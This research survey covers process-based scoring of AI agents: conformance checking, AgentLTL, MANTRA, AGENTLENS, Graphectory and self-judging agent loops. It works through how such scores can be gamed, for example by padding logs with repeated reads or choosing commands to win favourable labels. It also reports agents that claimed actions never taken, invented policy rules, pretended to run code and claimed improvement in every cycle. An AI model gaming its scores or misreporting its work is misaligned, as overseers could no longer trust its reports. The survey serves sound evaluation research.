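Training on outcomes alone made runs on SWE-bench Verified 43% longer, so activity can increase even when it isn't rewarded. A count of repeated commands after outcome-only training would therefore have been useful in the Lean4AgenticRL experiment. SWE-MILE solved more tasks with hardly any increase in turns. When Cui and colleagues removed both potentials and kept the rest of the method, runs on SWE-bench Verified averaged 115.5 turns and the share of solved tasks fell to 59.4%. But they didn't count repeated actions, so SWE-MILE's shorter runs may reflect better choices of what to read and edit as well as less repetition.

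The method only runs the task's tests after each change to the code, so it avoids the compute-intensive continuations needed to estimate the probability of success. The tests run in a copy of the environment while the agent continues working, which adds about two seconds to an attempt. But the method requires existing tests and, for the reading reward, an existing list of the relevant files. Stage conditions can cover tasks that have neither, but they rely on a judge that the agent may learn to mislead.

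## Checking an agent's log against a written process

A program can replace the judge if somebody writes the process down precisely enough to compare it with a log. Businesses needed to make this kind of comparison long before AI agents existed. For example, a company's auditors want to know whether its written procedure for paying invoices matches the database of what its staff did. Process mining is the study of such records, and conformance checking is the part of it that compares them with a process.

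The records form an event log, which lists the activities in each case (one invoice, for example) in the order they happened. A process model defines the allowed sequences. For an agent, each run is a case and each tool call is an event. Somebody first has to decide which calls count as which activity, which isn't always obvious because a single shell command can change a file and then run the tests.

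### Fitness and precision

Fitness measures how well a process model can reproduce a log. Precision measures how closely the model keeps to the behaviour in the log, and it falls if the model allows many sequences that never occur. A model that permits any action at any time fits every log perfectly, but it has very low precision, so its high fitness means nothing. (In Dariani and colleagues' chemistry experiments, precision described an agent's calls. Here it describes the model.)

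An early way to compute fitness is token replay, which treats the process as a network of places and moves tokens through it. Each action takes a token from the place before it and puts one in the place after it. If the log contains an action whose token isn't there, the program adds the missing token and carries on. With m missing tokens, c consumed, r left over at the end and p produced, the fitness is

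½ × (1 − m/c) + ½ × (1 − r/p)

Arya Adriansyah, Wil van der Aalst and colleagues later developed alignments. An alignment pairs the log with the complete path through the process that fits it best. An action that appears only in the log costs 1, a step that appears only on the path also costs 1, and matching pairs are free. The fitness is then

1 − cost / (log length + length of the shortest complete path)

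The denominator is what the alignment would cost if nothing matched.

### How sixteen reads raise the score

The three logs from the beginning show how these formulas treat empty activity. In log A, the agent completes the process of read, edit, test and submit, with one allowed repeat of the reading. In log B, the agent stops after one read, and in log C, it stops after sixteen.

The shortest complete path has four steps. Log A has no deviations and scores 1. Logs B and C are each missing the edit, the test and the submission, which count as three deviations. Log B scores 1 − 3/(1 + 4), or 0.4, while log C scores 1 − 3/(16 + 4), or 0.85. Log C's fifteen extra reads match the process, so they lengthen the log without adding deviations, and the three missing steps lower its score less.

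An agent that does nothing but read n times scores 1 − 3/(n + 4), which approaches 1 as n grows. An agent that reads, edits and submits without testing scores 0.857. Eighteen reads alone score 0.864, so an agent that never edited the code ranks above one that only skipped the test.

Token replay has the same weakness. Each repeated read consumes the token waiting for the edit and produces it again, which adds one to the totals of tokens consumed and produced. If we count the token that starts the process and the one due at the end, log B has two tokens produced, two consumed, one missing and one left over, and scores 0.5. Log C has seventeen produced and seventeen consumed, but still only one missing and one left over, so it scores 0.94.

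Dividing the number of deviations by the length of the log makes sense in an audit, where one deviation in a hundred recorded steps is milder than one in five. But when the score becomes a target, an agent can improve it by making its log longer.

Several changes to the formula stop this:

| Score | Log A | Log B | Log C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replay | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Alignment fitness | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
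| Share of the four steps completed | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alignment fitness, at most two reads allowed | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Share of steps completed, minus 0.02 per action | 0.90 | 0.23 | −0.07 |

Counting the missing steps without dividing by the log's length stops empty reads from improving the score, but it doesn't penalise them. Limiting the number of reads does, because fourteen of the sixteen then add a penalty of 1 each. The limit would equally penalise an agent that had to read sixteen different files to find the bug.

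A penalty per action also lowers log C's score, but it works badly with alignment fitness. A second read raises alignment fitness from 0.4 to 0.5, so the penalty has to exceed 0.1 to cancel the gain. A complete run of ten actions would then score below zero, while log B would score almost 0.3, so the agent would do better to give up. If the score is instead the share of steps completed, any penalty makes an empty read lower the score. At 0.02 per action, a complete run still scores higher than log B if it takes no more than 38 actions. Coding agents often need more than that, so their penalty would have to be smaller.

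### Safety and liveness

Designers can also write a process as a list of separate rules. A safety rule forbids something, such as editing a file before reading it or submitting untested code. A liveness rule requires the agent to do something eventually, such as submit a patch.

A single action can break a safety rule permanently, so a program that checks each action in advance can block the violation. The program can't detect a violation of a liveness rule until the run ends, because the agent might still take the required step before then.

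Logs B and C satisfy both of the safety rules above, and so does an empty log. An agent that only reads can satisfy every safety rule that doesn't restrict reading, so it would get a perfect score if only those rules counted. A liveness rule lowers the score, but only after the agent has used up its budget. If the rule includes a deadline, such as submitting within fifty actions, the violation is certain once the fiftieth action passes without a submission, and a program can stop the run then.

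Conditional rules need similar care. An agent that never searches satisfies the rule "Every search is eventually followed by a citation", even if it cites nothing.

### The AgentLTL rule language

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, developed a language for writing such rules about tool calls. It is based on linear temporal logic, a standard notation for statements about what happens over time, and on DECLARE, an earlier system for describing business processes by rules. The requirement that a citation follows every search becomes

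G(search → F cite)

where G means "at every point" and F means "at this point or later". Other rules can require a call to a certain tool, a number of calls, an order, or particular arguments. A rule can also apply to each item in a list, for example to require that the agent process every number an earlier call returned.

Each rule has a weight, and the score of a run is

1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

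In the experiments, a rule about the order of the whole sequence has a weight of 4. Rules about pairs of calls and rules about the number of calls each have a weight of 3, and rules about taking the right branch have a weight of 2. Rules about exact arguments have a weight of only 1, so that one early arithmetic error doesn't ruin the score.

The formula doesn't divide by the length of the log, so extra reads don't shrink the penalty for a missing step. Whether extra reads lower the score depends on the rules. The order rule requires the listed calls to appear in the right order but allows other calls in between. For counts, Elkoussy and Perez specify exact numbers in their list of rule types, but their sample output uses "at least three".

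That difference matters. Suppose one rule requires a read (weight 2), another requires the order read, edit, test, submit (weight 4), and a third concerns the number of reads (weight 3):

| Rule on the number of reads | Log A | Log B | Log C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| At least two | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Exactly two | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Requiring at least two reads rewards the agent for a second read even if it learns nothing from it. Requiring exactly two removes the advantage of reading more, but a rule is either kept or broken, so the third read lowers the score by the rule's weight of 3 points and the next thirteen don't lower it further. The language can therefore limit repetition only if the designer knows the right number and sets it as a maximum.

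### Measuring and enforcing the rules

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve artificial procedures, such as looping until a total reaches a target or processing each item in a list. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like `tool_a`, so models couldn't guess the procedure or the answer from general knowledge. For each task, the researchers first ran a program that carried out the procedure, then generated the rules from the calls it made.

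Models' compliance with the procedure often did not match their accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of tasks correctly but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order. Qwen3-Next-80B had a much higher compliance score, 0.874 against 0.735, but answered only 43.3% correctly. According to Elkoussy and Perez, many of the order violations seem to come from models taking shortcuts, such as sending several calls at once when the procedure requires them one after another. This shortcut was mostly harmless with these arithmetic tools, but it wouldn't be if the first call were an approval and the second a payment.

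The same rules can control an agent during a run. Before each tool call, a program adds the proposed call to the log and blocks the call if it would break a rule in a way that no later step could fix. This works for safety rules and for limits on the number of calls, but the program can't check rules about what must eventually happen until the run ends.

In the milder of two settings, the agent received a warning and could override it by immediately repeating the same call. Compliance rose for five of the seven models, and the average share of correct answers rose by 1.9 percentage points. This gain came from Gemma-4-31B, which rose from 50.8% to 91.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rose from 55.6% to 78.6%. The other five models answered fewer tasks correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 94.4% to 71.1%, although its compliance improved. In the stricter setting, a run ended after repeated violations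 of the same rule, and all seven models answered fewer tasks correctly than without enforcement.

Enforcement can also create activity. Gemma-4-26B received about 96,000 warnings in 360 runs, or roughly 270 per run, though a call that breaks several rules may count more than once. It made about ten more calls per run than without enforcement, and its share of correct answers fell from 32.5% to 30.0%. Elkoussy and Perez report that models almost always heeded the warnings, but they count a warning as heeded if the model abandons the blocked call, so a model that tries one wrong call after another would still be counted as heeding them.

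### Training with the rules

To use the rules in training, Elkoussy and Perez gave half the weight of the reward to the compliance score. A quarter depended on the answer, and the last quarter on the similarity between the agent's calls and the correct ones:

reward = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × answer + 0.25 × e^(−d)

Here d is the number of changes that would turn one list of calls into the other. A missing call, an extra call or a call to the wrong tool counts as 1, and a call to the right tool with the wrong arguments counts as 0.5. One extra call in an otherwise perfect run lowers the last term from 0.25 to 0.09. Ten extra calls reduce it almost to zero, so any further ones barely lower the score.

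They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 300 short tasks that needed at most eight tool calls. On the full benchmark, its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and its compliance score from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Before training, the model had cycled through the tools without making progress, so rewarding it for following a process clearly reduced empty activity in this case.

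The improvement extended beyond familiar tasks. Correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% on two procedures that the researchers had kept out of training, and from 23.1% to 61.5% on familiar procedures with renamed tools. The number of calls hardly changed on these shorter tasks, so the model improved there by making better calls rather than fewer.

The cause of the shorter runs is less certain. The reward penalized surplus calls through the comparison with the correct list and, where the rules used exact numbers, through the compliance score. Elkoussy and Perez don't report training with either part alone, so the compliance rules may not have stopped the repetition. Some runs may also have become too short, because correct runs at the fourth of the benchmark's five difficulty levels take roughly 20 to 45 calls, far more than the trained model's average.

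A separate experiment shows how an agent can satisfy a rule by writing nothing that can be checked. Three models had to find where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects. The rule required every file, function and other identifier named in the answer to appear in a file the agent had read. When the researchers told Gemma-4-31B to use only what it had read, or else to say that it didn't know, the share of runs that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. But 71.4% of the runs that satisfied it were refusals, which named no files or functions. Refusing is better than inventing an answer, but a refusal satisfied the rule just as a correct answer backed by evidence would.

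### Compliance tests written from manuals

Writing rules by hand takes expertise and time, particularly if the process is described in a long manual for human staff. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automated most of this work. A language model reads part of a manual, invents a request that an employee or customer might make, and writes checks for it. In one example, an employee asks for a monitor that is in stock. The checks require the agent to look at the inventory before assigning someone to fetch the monitor, and forbid it from ordering a new one.

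The model may get the checks wrong, so it also writes a second description of the same part of the manual, called a world model. The world model states what must be true before each tool call and what changes after it. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, then searches for a sequence of up to 16 calls that passes the checks but breaks the world model's conditions. It also searches for sequences that the world model allows but a single check rejects.

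In an early version of the monitor example, the checks required both calls but did not specify their order. Z3 found a sequence in which the agent assigned the picker first and looked at the inventory afterwards. The language model then added the missing ordering rule. If a conflict remained after five rounds, the system set the task aside for a person to review.

The final benchmark contains 285 of the 703 generated tasks and covers six areas, including airline bookings, retail and cabin safety. The checks and the world model can agree and both be wrong, because the same language model could misread the manual twice in the same way. Anand and colleagues inspected the tasks that had passed automatically and found no such case, though they removed a few tasks for other faults.

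The finished checks need no judge. They can require or forbid a call, accept one of several calls, and specify an order. Some order rules apply only if the agent makes a particular call, so an agent that does nothing passes them. Others require both calls to occur. The checks have no operator for counting calls, so they can't allow three readings of a record and forbid a fourth. Logs B and C would therefore fail the same checks.

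Anand and colleagues had six models attempt each task five times, and none reached very high compliance. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76% failed because the agent omitted a required call or a call that another call had to precede or follow. Skipped steps are common on these tasks, but the figure doesn't show that they are more common than needless steps, because the checks had no category for harmless repeated calls.

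### Successes that break procedure

An outcome measure can miss skipped steps. If a manual requires a safety check before an operation, an agent that skips the check can still leave the database in the correct final state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) estimated how often agents broke the required procedure in runs reported as successes. They used the benchmark τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in which agents help simulated customers under a written company policy.

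A success counted as sound only if the agent also followed the policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. GPT-5 judged all of this from the transcripts.

| Agent | Retail: successes | Retail: sound successes | Airline: successes | Airline: sound successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
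| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes broke at least one condition. Excluding those successes changed the ranking, and Mistral-Large-3 no longer beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks. Agents were also less dependable than the averages suggest. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks, but it succeeded all four times without breaking a condition on only 24%.

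GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents, so it may have graded its own runs more leniently. Cao and colleagues manually checked all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the rejections for each agent. This is good evidence that the violations were real, but it doesn't show how many the judge missed, because they checked only the runs the judge had flagged.

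Many of the violations also involved wrong information rather than skipped steps. Mistral-Large-3 often made up flight details or miscalculated refunds, and all three agents described rules that didn't exist. A program that checks only the order and arguments of tool calls would miss most of these. It would be better at catching another recurring fault, in which GPT-5 promised customers an action and then never made the tool call.

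Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* that tests of agents in critical fields should always cover the process as well as the answer. They saw research agents take an answer from a photo's caption without analysing the photo, rely on the abstract of a paper they were supposed to read, and pretend to run code. Such an agent may answer correctly only until the caption or the agent's memory is out of date.

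Their remedy is a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each task. A language model reads the whole trajectory and answers them. The compliance score is the share of yes answers, and the designer can give important steps extra weight. One task was to find how many points the older drivers had scored in a Formula 1 race. The twelve questions included whether the agent had searched for the race calendar, whether it had identified the right race, and whether it had added up the points with a code interpreter.

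GPT-4.1 solved this task with a compliance score of 84, losing points because it did the sum internally. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but chose the wrong drivers and failed. The study covered only 20 tasks, so it is weak evidence of how the models compare in general, but it shows that an agent can follow a procedure almost perfectly without getting the right answer.

### Skipped steps and empty steps

The methods in these papers were built to catch agents that do too little, so an agent that does too much can pass most of them. Suppose an agent reads the same unchanged file a hundred times, then edits the code correctly, tests it and submits it. Its alignment fitness is 1, since the process allows repeated reading. It passes an order rule in AgentLTL and any check in MANTRA that requires the four steps. Gritta and colleagues would also give it full marks, because they check whether the agent took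 a step, not how often. They warn that even the best judges can overlook needless tool use. On the Formula 1 task, GPT-4.1-mini built up about 750,000 tokens of context, compared with just over 400,000 for GPT-4.1, yet had the higher compliance score.

Cao and colleagues did measure needless calls, using a judge that gave each agent an efficiency score. Kimi-K2-Thinking's score fell from 0.89 on retail tasks to 0.76 on airline tasks because it repeated identical calls. But efficiency isn't one of the six conditions, so a success with many repeated calls can still count as sound. Their measure does rule out runs like log C, because a run that fails to achieve its result scores zero however well it followed the policy.

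Requiring a result therefore deals with runs that contain only empty activity, but not with empty activity in runs that succeed. Only a limit or penalty on the number of actions deals with that. Like the call budgets used in training, it depends on knowing roughly how many actions the task needs, and nobody knows in advance how many files an agent must read to find an unfamiliar bug.

A narrower rule can work without a number. AgentLTL lets designers add their own tests to the language, so a rule could forbid rereading a file that hasn't changed since the last read. This would stop the hundred identical reads and still let an agent open sixteen different files. But like the guard in Lean4AgenticRL, it would catch some useful repeats and miss an agent that opens one irrelevant file after another.

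## Scoring a run by its likeness to successful runs

Somebody has to write a process down before a program can check it, but nobody may know the right steps for an unfamiliar bug. If agents have already fixed that bug several times, their runs can serve as the standard instead. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scores a coding agent's run by how closely it resembles runs that passed the task's tests.

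The team, from Microsoft and the University of Illinois, collected 2,614 runs of the OpenHands agent with eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Forty-seven of these tasks each had at least five passing runs, which the team considers enough to set a standard. The main results come from the 1,815 runs on those tasks (1,136 passed and 679 failed).

### Merging runs into a graph

A program first labels each action in a log with one of four stages. Exploration covers reading and searching, implementation covers edits, verification covers tests and other checks, and orchestration covers bookkeeping and steps in which the agent only thinks. The label can depend on earlier actions. Opening a source file with the agent's reading tool counts as exploration if the agent has not yet made any edits, but as verification if it has already edited that file. Printing the same file with the shell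 command `cat` always counts as exploration.

To check the labels, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions and reached a consensus on 192. The program matched the consensus on 93.8% of those. In Sahoo and colleagues' table, nine of the 63 actions that the program labelled as verification were something else, and it missed only one of the 55 real checks. They describe its mistakes as cautious, with checks labelled as exploration, but the table shows the opposite.

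The program then merges five passing runs of a task into a graph, called a prefix tree acceptor. Runs that begin with the same actions share a path until they diverge. Two actions count as the same if, for example, they read overlapping parts of one file or run similar searches. Each path through the graph is a known solution, so an agent can take any of several routes and still resemble a success. The graph never includes the run that the program is scoring.

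### The four signals

The program compares a new run with the graph in four ways:

- Alignment is an F1 score against the best-matching path. It combines the share of the path's actions that the run contains in the right order with the share of the run's actions that match the path.
- Coverage is the share of actions in the whole graph, on all its branches, that the run contains in any order.
- Coherence measures whether the run moves forward through the stages.
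- Timing compares the mix of stages in the first, middle and last third of the run with the mix in the graph.

With each signal on a scale from 0 to 100, the combined score is

score = 0.20 × alignment + 0.15 × coverage + 0.30 × coherence + 0.35 × timing

Coherence, before scaling, is

forward / (forward + backward) × (1 − r/T)

A move from exploration to implementation counts as forward, as does any move to orchestration. A move from verification to exploration counts as backward, and staying in the same stage counts as neither. T is the total number of moves, including those within a stage, and r is the number of blind retries, in which the agent repeats similar actions in the hope that one will work. A run with six forward moves, two backward moves, four moves within a stage and four blind retries scores 0.75 × (1 − 4/12) = 0.5.

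Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights by trying combinations on 278 other runs and keeping the one that best separated passing runs from failing ones. Coherence and timing together received 65% of the weight, although nobody had decided in advance that order should matter more than content.

In the full evaluation, a randomly chosen passing run outscored a randomly chosen failing run about 77% of the time (an AUROC of 0.766), against 50% by chance. With a fixed cutoff, the score classified 72.0% of runs correctly, compared with 63% for guessing that every run passed. A simpler method, which compares a run with each passing run separately and takes the best match, had an AUROC of 0.805. Sahoo and colleagues prefer the graph because it also shows where a run left the known routes.

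The score partly measures a model's habits. When the researchers left a model's own runs out of the graphs, scores fell for seven of the eight models, by as much as 3.8 points.

### Weak runs that pass the tests

Sahoo and colleagues grade passing runs with a second formula, which uses some of the same signals and adds 10 points for passing. They call a passing run "Ideal" at 70 points or more and a "Lucky Pass" below 47. Of the passing runs, 20.2% were Ideal and 10.7% were Lucky Passes. The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest pass rate, but 18.7% of its passing runs were Lucky Passes.

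These percentages depend on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, because the researchers derived it from the first formula and applied it to the second. The 122 Lucky runs are also a mixed group:

| Kind of run | Runs | Average actions | Average wasted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fix without any check | 19 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Repeated attempts until one works | 42 | 35.6 | 19.6 |
| Partial fix that the tests accept | 41 | 12.1 | 1.2 |
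| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 3.2 |
| Valid but unusual solution | 15 | 15.5 | 0.7 |

Only the second and fourth kinds consist mainly of empty activity, and they account for 47 runs, about 4% of all successes. Most of the other runs did too little, and the 15 unusual solutions may have nothing wrong with them.

All five runs with long exploration came from GPT-4.1. On a Django task, it made a one-line fix and confirmed at step 43 that the tests passed. It then kept reading the same directories until step 100, and used 2.62 million tokens in total.

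One task from the Requests library accounts for 16 of the Lucky runs. In one of them, GPT-4.1 read and searched files for 34 steps and made no edit, but still passed. GPT-5.3-Codex also passed, after writing only a script to reproduce the bug. Unless the logs are incomplete, unchanged code passes this task's tests. The process score was a better guide here than the test result, since it gave GPT-4.1's run 22 out of 100.

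### Repetition in runs that pass

Sahoo and colleagues also counted five kinds of waste. They ignored any pattern in the task's graph, so repetition that was part of a known solution didn't count as waste. The following table gives the wasted steps as averages over the runs in which each pattern occurs. The last column is calculated from the numbers of passing and failing runs.

| Pattern | Passing runs with it | Failing runs with it | Steps wasted, passing | Steps wasted, failing | Share of runs with it that failed |
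|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression loops | 38.7% | 39.5% | 15.5 | 12.2 | 38% |
| Blind retries | 46.0% | 44.9% | 5.6 | 7.7 | 37% |
| Redundant steps | 50.7% | 47.6% | 3.7 | 5.3 | 36% |
| Unnecessary exploration | 6.1% | 9.6% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 48% |
| Cyclic patterns | 33.6% | 44.5% | 4.6 | 7.8 | 44% |

The paper's text lists regression loops among the patterns slightly more common in passing runs, but its table shows them slightly more common in failing runs. The difference is less than a percentage point and means little.

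Of all 1,815 runs, 37% failed. Of those with redundant steps, 36% failed, so a redundant step in a log is practically no help in predicting whether the agent solved the task. Cyclic patterns and unnecessary exploration (looking at files that no known solution needed) are better warning signs, but more than half of the runs with either pattern passed.

The amount of repetition is slightly more informative than its presence. Averaged over all runs, redundant steps accounted for 1.9 wasted steps per passing run and 2.5 per failing run, while cyclic patterns accounted for 1.5 and 3.5. But ranking runs by these counts would still put many good ones near the bottom. Redundant steps occurred in 57.2% of Ideal runs and only 24.6% of Lucky ones, partly because many Lucky runs were too short to contain any.

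By contrast, repetition was strongly linked to failure in the text games that Yu and colleagues studied. Coding agents may more often have a good reason to repeat an action.

### Counting loops without a standard

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, reached a similar conclusion without comparing runs to known solutions. Their method, Graphectory, turns a single run into a graph with a node for each distinct action. When the agent repeats an action, the path loops back to an existing node. The number of loops, their average length and the number of nodes measure how much effort the agent made. Liu and colleagues write that these values alone cannot show whether the effort was useful.

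Liu and colleagues applied the method to 4,000 runs, which covered two agents and four models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Unsolved tasks generally produced larger graphs with more loops. But for Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the four models, most measures didn't differ significantly between solved and unsolved tasks. It gathered more context and ran more tests even when it succeeded, and it showed more of the patterns the researchers class as inefficient than weaker models did.

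The averages in Sahoo and colleagues' data show the same pattern. On their second formula, which automatically adds 10 points for a pass, GPT-4.1's passing runs averaged 54.7 and its failing runs 34.6. Without those 10 points, the gap is about 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5's passing runs averaged 67.4 and its failing runs 57.7, so without the automatic points its failing runs scored about as high as its passing ones. How an agent works may therefore be least related to the result when the model is strong.

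Waste is also hard to recognise automatically. Liu and colleagues manually checked 15% of their graphs for patterns such as large loops and long stretches in one stage. They confirmed that many of these patterns were inefficient when the agent was looking for the bug or editing code. In one such run, the agent made 183 replacement commands on one file, and none led to a successful fix. But they judged none of the patterns that the program flagged during patch validation to be inefficient.

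Loops can still be useful as a signal to intervene. Liu and colleagues built a monitor that follows a run as it happens and warns the agent when it goes in circles, skips a stage or stays in one stage too long. They tested it on 86 cases in which SWE-agent had got into such trouble repeatedly:

| Model | Cases | Solved without monitor | Solved with monitor | Steps without monitor | Steps with monitor |
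|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41.4 | 28.3 |
| Devstral-Small | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 99.5 | 39.6 |

The share of runs with loops fell from 100% to less than 10% for every model, but this figure overstates the change. The monitor deletes the latest step from the record when it detects a loop, so some loops disappear from the log whether or not the agent behaves better. The share of solved tasks is better evidence, though the comparison favours the monitor. Without the monitor, a task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in every repeated run that showed the problem. The increase is also only about ten solved tasks in total.

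### The score as a training target

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that their quality scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Nobody has reported such training, so the following argument is based on the formulas, not on experiments.

The combined score would penalize the simplest form of empty activity, which is repeating one kind of action. An agent that reads sixteen times and stops never moves to another stage, so its coherence is zero. Alignment and coverage also limit the benefit of repetition, because each action in the graph can match only one action in the run. If the graph contains one read of a file, a second read adds no coverage and lowers alignment.

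This limit is weak because alignment carries only 20% of the weight. A run that contains everything on the best path can lose at most 20 points through padding, provided the padding doesn't affect the other signals. Coverage can even reward needless reading. It counts every branch of the graph, so an agent can raise its score by also opening files that only other solutions needed.

Coherence and timing depend mostly on labels. An agent that reads irrelevant files, makes a pointless edit and rereads the edited file is labeled as exploring, implementing and verifying in the right order. If the proportions also match the graph, these two signals earn 65 points, which is above the 46.4 cutoff that best separated passing from failing runs in the pilot data. The formula doesn't depend on whether a test passes or whether the verification included one.

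Suppose the graph has a single path of three reads, an edit and two tests. An agent makes four reads, an edit and a test, and four of these six actions match the path. It then opens the edited file three more times with its reading tool. These reads match nothing, but each counts as verification:

| Signal | Before the extra reads | After | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 66.7 | 53.3 | −2.7 |
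| Coverage | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| Coherence | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Timing | 79.3 | 93.6 | +5.0 |
| Combined score | 81.1 | 83.4 | +2.4 |

Timing improves because the last third of the run is now all verification, as it is in the graph. The agent gains 2.4 points even though it learned nothing from the three reads. If the agent had used `cat`, the same reads would have counted as a return to exploration and lowered its coherence, so training could also teach it which command to use.

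The gain depends on the reads not counting as blind retries. If all three did, coherence would drop to 62.5 and the agent would lose about 9 points overall. The paper gives a cluster of identical edits as its example of blind retries and doesn't make clear whether repeated reads count. An agent might avoid the penalty anyway by opening a different part of the file each time. Such reads would also reduce the penalty for real retries, because the formula divides the number of retries by the number of moves. The same weakness let sixteen reads raise alignment fitness in conformance checking.

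Adding the outcome to the score would help only if it had enough weight. The second formula gives 10 points for passing, but an agent could gain more than that by improving the order of its stages. Developers could avoid this by using the score only to compare runs that passed, although padding could still raise the scores of those runs.

Some researchers already use process scores to choose which finished runs a model should imitate. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) explains that a model trained by imitation copies every step, including needless searches and loops in runs that passed. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) proposes a score for ranking successful coding runs by their focus and stability. In *ClawTrack* (2026), models of three sizes trained on the 5,000 runs with the highest process scores did better than the same models trained on 5,000 random successful runs.

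Using the score to choose among finished runs is less risky than using it for reinforcement learning, as with scores from process reward models. But if developers train a model on the chosen runs, collect new runs from that model and select again, the score begins to work like a reward.

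## An autonomous loop that judges its own progress

A score based on earlier successes only works for tasks that agents have solved before. Some agents pursue goals that have no known solution and no final test, such as getting more people to sign up for a website. They usually work in a loop. The agent makes a change, something decides whether it helped, and the next cycle begins with little human involvement. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering*, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told a developer conference that he no longer prompts Claude himself and that his job is "to write loops."

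The simplest way to judge each cycle is to let the loop do it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a consumer web service that did this. The paper is a preliminary draft by independent researchers in South Korea.

### Fifty-seven accepted cycles

The service's loop ran for 61 cycles over about six weeks. It accepted a cycle if the agent had produced a new analytical frame, meaning a new way of looking at the service's situation. The loop evaluated 57 of the cycles and accepted them all, while traffic, sign-ups, payments and search indexing stayed flat or at zero.

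The agent noticed the stagnation, but this didn't stop the loop, because an analysis of the stagnation could itself count as a new frame. A filter for repeated actions might not have helped either, since each analysis could differ from the last. The agent probably wasn't gaming the rule in the sense used here, because Park and Choi mention no training on the rule, and the agent produced the new frames that the loop required.

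The service then changed the rule so that a separate program read the site's own records and rejected a cycle if the outside measures were all zero and the agent had no evidence such as a code commit or a live page. The agent had to read each rejection before starting the next cycle. The agent immediately switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. But a commit is also an activity, and Park and Choi don't report that sign-ups rose. They present the deployment as the motivation for their experiment, not as proof, because it is a single case with no comparison.

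### Three gates for the same agent

In the experiment, an agent had six cycles to improve a small web app with a landing page, several sign-up steps and marketing text. Its goal was to raise conversions, the number of simulated visitors who signed up. A simulator calculated conversions from four properties of the app: whether the page had a clear call to action, how large the page was, how many steps the sign-up took and how long the text was. The simulated visitors stayed the same throughout a run, so only changes to the app could change conversions.

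The agent didn't know the formula and couldn't reach the simulator, which ran on a separate network. Before each run, Park and Choi put a secret string on the simulator's network and confirmed that the agent couldn't retrieve it. The agent could therefore raise conversions only by changing the app.

After each change, a gate decided whether to keep it or restore the previous version. Park and Choi compared three gates:

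- The self-report gate kept a change if the agent had edited files and given a reason for the edit.
- The judge gate used a stronger model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts, but never saw the conversions. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can make a page heavier and lower conversions.
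- The measured gate kept a change only if conversions rose.

Each gate had three runs, for 54 cycles in total. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but conversions fell or stayed the same in 30 of them (56%). Because the agent always claimed an improvement, its claims can't be used to tell whether a particular change worked.

The counts in the table below are calculated from the rates Park and Choi report. The conversions are averages over three runs, which started at 33.3.

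| Gate | Changes kept | Kept changes that brought no improvement | Real improvements rejected | Peak conversions | Final conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 18 of 18 | 10 (56%) | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 9 of 18 | 4 (44%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured | 8 of 18 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The judge's row is the informative part of this table, because much of the table follows from the design. The self-report gate accepts every change, so its 56% is the agent's own rate of unhelpful changes. The measured gate can't accept a change that brings no improvement, so its rate had to be zero.

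The judge accepted five of eight helpful changes and four of ten unhelpful ones, and all four of those unhelpful changes lowered conversions. It did better than the self-report gate, but these counts are weak evidence that it could tell helpful changes from unhelpful ones. A gate that picked nine of the 18 changes at random would do at least as well about 32% of the time.

The judge's reasons were sensible. It accepted a styled opening section with a list of benefits as a clean change, and conversions fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. It accepted short social proof (a sign that other people use the service) above the sign-up button, and conversions fell by 10. It also rejected rewrites that raised conversions by 15 and 16 because it suspected broken links.

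Park and Choi argue that a better judge wouldn't solve this problem. The judge could detect that a page had grown, but the files contained no information about how strongly visitors would react. Human experts also have difficulty predicting this. Park and Choi cite research by Ron Kohavi and colleagues on online experiments, in which around two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to improve the metric or made it worse.

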